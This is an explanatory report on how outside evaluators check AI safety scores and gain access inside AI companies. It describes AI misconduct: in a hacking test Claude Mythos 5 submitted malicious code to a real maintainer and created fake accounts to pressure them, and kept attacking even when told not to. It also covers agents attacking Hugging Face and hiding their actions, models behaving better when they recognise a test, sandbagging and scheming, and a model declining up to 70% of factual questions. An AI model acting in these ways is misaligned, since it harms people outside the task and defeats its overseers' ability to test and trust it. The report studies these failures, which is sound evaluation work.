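A signed record can show that a test produced a particular score, but not whether the score was a fluke or came from a bug. A second tester can look for both, and what they find depends on how much of the original test they replace. The table lists four kinds of check, starting with the one that replaces least.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
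|---|---|---|
| Rescore the saved transcripts | Wrong marks, unnoticed cheating, a score that someone edited | Lucky runs, crashes, wrong settings, falsified transcripts |
| Run the same harness again | Lucky runs, a model that has changed since the first test | Bugs in the harness, broken tasks |
| Build a new harness for the same tasks | Bugs and odd settings in the first harness | Broken tasks, memorised answers |
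| Test the same claim with new tasks | Broken tasks, memorised answers | Mistaken assumptions that both sets of tasks share |

A model that fixes the bug but can't guess the function name `get_annotation` will fail one SWE-bench Verified task in any harness. OpenAI had to test Astra on 20 newly disclosed flaws to find out how far its perfect score on ExploitBench depended on memory. But the more a second tester changes, the harder it is to explain a mismatch. If a model does worse on new tasks, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

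Rescoring usually takes fewer resources than any other check, and it can still be revealing. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches that models had written during Epoch AI's earlier runs. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) They also reviewed the original human fixes, which showed how strict they were with code that the projects had already accepted. METR did not have to rerun any model, but the three projects account for only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

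A second reading can also find whole runs that the first one missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the transcript of its fourth break-in only after gathering files for METR, because the AI agents that did the first search had missed the set it was in.

### How far apart can two scores be?

Suppose a developer's model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and an outsider who repeats the test gets 48 of 100. The 95% interval for the gap is

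*d* ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *d* is the gap, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks. Here it is 12 ± 13.7 points. That range includes zero, so the scores do not establish a conflict.

| Developer's score | Outsider's score | Tasks on each side | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 100 | −2 to 26 points |
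| 60% | 48% | 500 | 6 to 18 points |
| 60% | 60% | 100 | −14 to 14 points |
| 60% | 60% | 500 | −6 to 6 points |

With 500 tasks in each run, the same 12-point gap would be a real disagreement. Two identical scores from 100 tasks each are weak confirmation, because the true scores could still be more than 10 points apart. If both runs score 60%, each would need about 740 tasks to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points.

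Two scores can be statistically compatible and still lead to opposite decisions. If the threshold for concern is 50%, a model that scores 60 out of 100 in one test and 48 in another exceeds it only in the first. Pooling the results gives 54%, with an interval of 47% to 61%, so even 200 runs are too few to tell whether the model's true rate is above 50%.

The formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples. If both sides used the same tasks and kept each task's result, they can compare the runs task by task and often get a narrower interval. Suppose the two runs differ on only 20 of the 100 tasks, with the developer's run succeeding on 16 and the outsider's on 4. The gap is still 12 points, but its interval is now about 4 to 20, which excludes zero. If the runs differ on 50 tasks, split 31 to 19, the interval is again about −2 to 26. A developer that publishes only its total prevents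 this comparison, which makes a real conflict harder to detect.

### Repeating developers' published scores

On a simple test, reruns have mostly matched what developers reported. Epoch AI ran eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the reported scores. GPT-5's reported score was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, with a reported score of 69.8% and a measured score of 67%. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

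Epoch AI's comparisons are good evidence against large exaggerations, but not against small ones. Its standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so it could detect only gaps larger than about 4 to 6 points. A developer that gained 3 points by publishing its best run would probably have passed. The reported score was higher in six of the eight comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.7 points.

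Agreement is harder to get when the model works as an agent. According to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 scored 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI's rerun got 68%. The formula above gives an interval of about 3 to 14 points for that gap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The blog attributes the gap to the scaffold. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11 points and another model's by up to 15. The task sets also differ. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. But those 16 can't explain much of the gap, because even if GPT-5.1 had solved all of them, its score on the full set would have been 69%.

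Epoch AI had also underestimated models. When it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. A rerun score below the developer's may therefore mean that the outsider elicited less of the model's ability. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it would be a mistake to treat the lower score as a correction.

Evaluators can find out whether a rerun confirms a result by changing one thing at a time. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit separate from the government's CAISI, did this for OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives their scores in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that only types commands, and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

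| Model | CAIS, plain scaffold | CAIS, Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | Not tested | 51.6% |

Switching to Codex removed almost all of the 15-point gap for GPT-5.4 nano and more than half of the gap for GPT-5.4. The remaining gaps are under 4 points. If each side ran the 731 public tasks once, chance could produce gaps of up to about 5 points. But OpenAI's score is higher in every case, so there may also be a small real difference.

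Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 was lower than the one CAIS got, so which company is ahead depends on which set of numbers is used. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6 points in the plain scaffold, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4 in the developers' own figures. Both comparisons can be accurate because they measure different things.

Agreement between CAIS and the developers would not show that the tasks are sound, because everyone who runs the benchmark gets the same broken tasks, about 30% of the total by OpenAI's estimate. The older SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, far above the roughly 84% that a model could reach without guessing or remembering hidden requirements. An outside tester confirmed that models score that high, but we can't tell from the score how much of it comes from remembering the answers.

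### Joint tests and swapped tests

Government institutes have run tests together, mostly to improve their methods rather than to check a developer's published number. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise in which Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A mistranslated question or a marker who misreads a local expression could lower the score in just one language, and an institute that worked only in English would miss the error.

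The network's third exercise tested agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, participants from eight countries and the European Commission looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They divided the work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. With three testers, a faulty setup at one might stand out from the other two.

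The exercises also showed that people can disagree about a result even when they read the same transcript. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which covers a later exercise, explains that automated and human markers may differ because they interpret the task and its context differently. For example, whether an agent leaked a secret can depend on who was entitled to see it. Rescoring such a test measures how far the markers agree, and if they often disagree, the marking rules need work before anybody reruns the model.

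In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot that came closer to the last row of the first table. Each company ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few errors but were less useful.

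These results couldn't confirm or refute any published score, because neither company repeated the other's tests. They could show whether a model's good behaviour extended to tests that its developer hadn't written. The comparisons between the companies' models are weaker evidence, because each company knew its own models far better and had built its tests while working on them, which could help or hurt those models' results. The companies are also rivals, although each knew that the other was about to publish results about its models.

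### Replaying an attack to test an explanation

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI used reruns to find out why a model had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test with internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

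Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have attacked because it thought that they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for the institute:

1. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and produced a summary of the work so far, which is how agents normally keep track of long tasks.
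2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model invented the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person.

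They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information, or 225 times per model. If Mythos 5 had attacked only out of confusion, it should have stopped once it could tell that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, it usually said that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also had a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

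The rerun provides strong evidence against simple confusion, which the original transcript alone could not have provided. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers also keep such files.

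Some details depend on how the question was asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5 from a different incident, and it published its own analysis of this incident on the same day as the institute. Their agreement gives the conclusion some support, but less than if the two teams had worked independently, because they had shared and discussed their findings. METR is also getting access to the transcripts.

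Järviniemi and colleagues then generated 100 new simulated hacking exercises to test the broader claim. Each had a legitimate target, and they measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
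| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 never got that far in the new exercises, although it often continued the attack in the replay. The replay began with an attack already under way and counted further preparation as continuing it, whereas in the new exercises a model had to start an attack itself. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because it reached its text limit before the exercise ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

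These rates are hard to interpret because a model's suspicions may change its behavior. A model that thinks its environment is fake may attack more freely than it would on the open internet. Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so the institute left it out of the main replay results. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often.

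The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors could therefore come from better alignment, better detection of tests, or both, and another rerun would not show which. The institute is working on more realistic simulations. Until it has them, the low rates are weak evidence about what the newer models would do on a real network.

### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test

An outsider can rerun an evaluation only if the model still exists in the form the developer tested. The UK institute could replay its incident because it still had access to Mythos 5. Customers can't use the helpful-only checkpoint that produced several of Mythos 5.1's virology scores. If a developer deletes such a checkpoint, outsiders can only reread the transcripts from its tests.

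The service that runs a model can distort the comparison even when the rerun uses the right model. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting for one model, so "low", "medium" and "high" all performed the same. Epoch AI also found that providers are worse at serving new models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test quickly.

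The developer's own service is the best reference for how a model should perform, but according to Epoch AI, it often offers weaker data security guarantees than other providers do. A tester with private questions can therefore often protect them better by using another provider, but the score will be less trustworthy.

Agents' scores can vary by several points between identical runs, so a careful rerun needs many attempts to average out chance, which is expensive. Evaluators usually run a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but Epoch AI ran it only four times per provider to save money. Evaluators of unreleased models are also short of time, as METR found with o1.

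Testers who seem independent may rely on the same code. Epoch AI's harness for SWE-bench Verified uses Inspect, the UK institute's software, so a bug in Inspect could affect both organisations' scores in the same way. CAIS found and fixed several faults in Harbor, the framework it used for SWE-Bench Pro. Two testers using the unrepaired version might have got the same wrong score. The UK institute's replay relied heavily on Claude Opus 5, which simulated the environment, classified the results and was also one of the models under test. A second team could check for bias by using another company's model to simulate the environment and classify the results.

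### Reviewing the gpt-oss tests instead of repeating them

OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat its most important tests of gpt-oss, two models whose weights it published in August 2025, mainly because of the cost. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the models, so testing the ordinary versions would not have been enough. OpenAI trained versions of the models to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework.

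OpenAI then asked outside experts to review its methods and results. In its 2025 post on external testing, it explained that few organisations other than the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such training, so a separate attempt would probably not have answered the question. Over several weeks, the reviewers received transcripts and details of the training, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their advice. By its own count, it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

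A review can catch some faults that a rerun would repeat. Suppose OpenAI had trained the model too briefly, or on poor biology data. Outsiders who followed the same training procedure would have got the same reassuring score, while an expert reading the procedure might have spotted the weakness. But reviewers who work from the developer's transcripts can't tell whether the training run was unlucky or the records are complete.

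OpenAI's argument about cost is convincing for the training but less so for the testing. It could have let outsiders try their own tasks on the versions it had already trained, which would have been much cheaper than repeating the training. Because those versions were built to be dangerous, OpenAI would have had to keep them on its own computers or trust the testers' security. Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the whole experiment. But if someone gets a more alarming result, OpenAI can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

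## What have outside evaluators proposed, and what have they been granted?

Outsiders can retest a public model without the developer's consent, but most other checks on a safety score require it. Nobody outside a company can rescore transcripts it keeps private, rerun a checkpoint it has deleted, or count tests it never published. Evaluators have therefore proposed conditions for working inside AI companies, known as embedded evaluation. Since September 2026, some companies have begun to let evaluators work inside them, with more access than outsiders had before, though less than they requested.

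OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises after the agents' attack on Hugging Face. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had promised a similar programme. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

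On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out five conditions in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, with only narrow redactions, and can speak freely to the company's board.
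4. Evaluators have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who conduct outside evaluations and would benefit from generous terms.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as a written example of such conditions. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and organises its own rules under the standard's main headings. Under these headings, an evaluator should obtain enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, keep control of its analysis, describe its methods and results openly, and protect sensitive information. SecureBio applies these rules to ordinary pre-release tests, so an evaluator can follow AEF-1 without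 being embedded.

### The case for working inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't assess. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

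The Hugging Face attack supports the first of these reasons. Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so evaluators who saw only models intended for release would never have tested it. METR also notes OpenAI's statement that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider and did not prevent the attack, so outsiders with the same access might also have missed the warning signs.

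Apollo Research wants outsiders to conduct "training-run assessments". The outsiders would examine checkpoints saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, records of the model's attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This could reveal whether training had rewarded a model for deceiving people, even if the finished model had learned to hide the deception.

Developers tend to describe a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, because a company's own teams know its systems best. It considers outside work most valuable when a model nears a danger threshold, a safeguard is new, or a test needs classified knowledge that the company lacks. The evaluators' letter doesn't dispute that companies should test their own models. It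 describes embedded evaluation as a complement to greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

### Access to models, records and people

The letter asks for access to the systems, data, tools and rooms that a senior employee would have when doing a comparable risk assessment, and for private conversations with staff. It exempts customers' data. SecureBio asks for less. Its rules call for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio didn't have enough access to judge some ability, it says so in its public report.

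An outside evaluator's access can grow during an investigation, as METR's did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. It also raised the team's rate limit for GPT-5.6 Sol tenfold, to 400 million tokens per minute, which mattered because AI agents did most of the reading.

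METR's team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but could not test explanations by replaying the attack, as UK AISI was able to do with Claude Mythos 5.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced longer visits by outside evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's efforts to align and control them.

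Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

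Critics made similar points to NPR about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee contacts the team, it has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so that employee can't raise a concern with Apollo without the company's knowledge.

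OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

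By December, Apollo was unhappy with how OpenAI applied the terms. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its short report doesn't include OpenAI's response to that complaint. If Meinke is right, Apollo can't say much about the rest of that model's training, or about any other model.

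Anthropic's arrangement sounds closer to the original promise. On 15 October the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. But "employee-like" has no agreed meaning, and a junior employee may see far less than the "highly privileged" staff described in the evaluators' letter.

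### Who pays, and who chooses the evaluator

Under the letter's conditions, a company may pay an evaluator if the payment doesn't depend on the findings, but the company may not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Evaluators differ on whether to accept payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and discloses this in its reports. METR takes no payment for its independent assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both accept free computing because they could hardly do the work without it. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

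Anthropic likewise says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Its first embedded evaluator, named in September, was Faculty, the AI arm of Accenture. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to an earlier article whose headline says that Anthropic is paying the firm and had admitted that evaluation should not work this way. Whether Faculty meets the letter's condition also depends on what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

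Goodfire's role at OpenAI is less clearly independent. The company will monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment written for them.

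Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the company's permission. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to screen people who will handle trade secrets, but the same power would let a company keep out a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why someone was rejected.

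In its report on the OpenAI investigation, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, and the report was unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher if METR did not rely on companies to invite it.

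Transluce will be in a similar position. It and OpenAI plan to conduct a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. The letter proposes funding that continues regardless of what the evaluator finds. Transluce's published terms let it take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but do not guarantee funding or future access.

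Using several evaluators should make it harder for one friendly organisation to shape the public's view. The letter proposes that they say where they disagree, which requires them to examine the same thing. But OpenAI has given each of its four partners a different focus. Apollo and METR will both look at training, so their findings may overlap, but if Transluce misjudges OpenAI's alignment tests, the other three may never notice.

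### Who decides what to examine

SecureBio insists on choosing its own methods and controlling its own analysis. It doesn't give developers the answers to its private questions, and it reports only overall scores, so that they can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents developers from spotting faulty questions.

At OpenAI, METR could choose its own methods within negotiated limits. The two agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which asked whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore describe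 the attack in detail without judging whether OpenAI had responded well.

METR's new assessment at OpenAI follows the same pattern. OpenAI chose the subject, its largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to the plan that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

Apollo has proposed starting from the developer's own safety claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator's job is to verify or refute those claims and report the result publicly. Apollo applies this to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

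1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

With claims like these, readers know what the developer is asserting and what would prove it wrong. One clear case of subversion during internal use refutes the third claim, but confirming it is much harder. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 internal runs. An evaluator that checks 10,000 runs at random has a 37% chance of finding nothing. To cut that chance to 5%, the evaluator has to check about 30,000 runs, or about 60,000 if its monitor notices only half of the attempts. The runs also have to be a random sample, so the evaluator needs to draw them itself.

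Neither side has a settled method for checking the other's claims. Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point, and experts can disagree about the evidence, as they did over an earlier safety case. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Part of its evidence was that human and AI auditors had found problems that researchers had deliberately trained into other models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that the planted problems were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a subtle one.

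METR also thought that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that Opus 4 recognised its alignment tests and behaved better in them. A model might learn in training to recognise a test without writing the thought down. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage. Anthropic had described it as unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, released the following year, was about 11 hours. Evaluators can therefore no longer rely on limited ability for reassurance about the strongest models, and they need better evidence about how those models behave.

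### The assurance checklist

Since an evaluator can't test everything, METR also asks developers to confirm the assumptions on which its conclusions depend. It used such an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI, and a similar one for its review of Anthropic's report. These are some of the statements it asked Anthropic to confirm:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to its risk thresholds.
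- Nobody had seen the model, or an earlier checkpoint, underperform on purpose or reason about doing so, and the company had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating.
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

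If any of these statements were false, a reassuring test result could be worthless. For example, a model that has been penalized for writing about cheating may cheat without writing about it, and reviewers who read its reasoning would find no sign of the cheating.

METR took two precautions against false answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, which is more freedom than Apollo has at OpenAI. But METR had interviewed only one employee when it published. That person's account broadly matched Anthropic's answers, but one interview is very weak support for such a long checklist.

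The checklist did expose one wrong answer. Anthropic first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, and a conclusion about hidden reasoning depended on that answer. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have made the mistake because it hadn't checked closely enough, not because anyone lied.

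The public can't see the answers because Anthropic did not let METR publish them. METR also could not verify some of the information itself, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4.

### Who controls publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters, relying mainly on two unnamed people who knew about the talks, then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's summary of the story, the companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

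The companies fear that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, especially when the same few organisations evaluate direct competitors, as METR does. But a ban would stop an evaluator from comparing two companies' practices first-hand, and there are few experienced evaluators. Having an employee watch the evaluators could also discourage other staff from speaking openly.

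Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it already knows choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but Anthropic keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. That right, even if temporary, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

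Published terms differ on what a developer may remove.

| Evaluator and work | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, its own rules | Confidential business information, but not poor results | Whether the cuts materially affect the conclusions |
| METR, review of Anthropic's 2025 report | Confidential information | Whether Anthropic's own redactions were justified, and whether they mattered |
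| METR, six days at OpenAI | Anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | Whether important information is missing |
| Apollo, pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |
| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI | Trade secrets and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

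In the 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in the company's risk report. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small, and the published report marked each one. They covered training details that could plausibly have helped competitors, and METR agreed with them. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing.

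OpenAI had more influence on METR's August 2026 report. Besides requesting redactions, it commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. A company's comments can make a report more accurate, since its staff know the facts best. Changes to tone are more worrying, because readers judge how serious an incident was partly by how the report describes it. Under the evaluators' letter, the company would have no say over tone.

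A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR ran into this problem in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

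Anthropic's reason is about safety as well as commercial interests, since faster progress at other companies could also be dangerous. But NPR reports that the result worried many people in the field. They have to take the strongest evidence for it on trust, because METR, which could tell readers in 2025 that they were missing little, could publish its conclusion a year later but not most of its best reasons.

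Under its terms, Transluce may test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about that model. The public will therefore learn nothing from these tests about harm inside the company before release, which was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. This meets part of the letter's demand for direct contact with boards, but it helps the public only if the committee acts on the findings.

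### Telling readers what is missing

If some secrecy is unavoidable, readers at least need to know what is being kept secret. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI agreed to this for the pilot. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what is rewarded in training and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

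According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know roughly where information is missing, but not whether it concerns a trade secret or a serious failure.

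Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This slightly discourages OpenAI from refusing requests. It also protects Transluce from misleading headlines, because "Transluce found no deception" means little if OpenAI declined to share the relevant transcripts. SecureBio guards against the same problem by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it can, and by issuing corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

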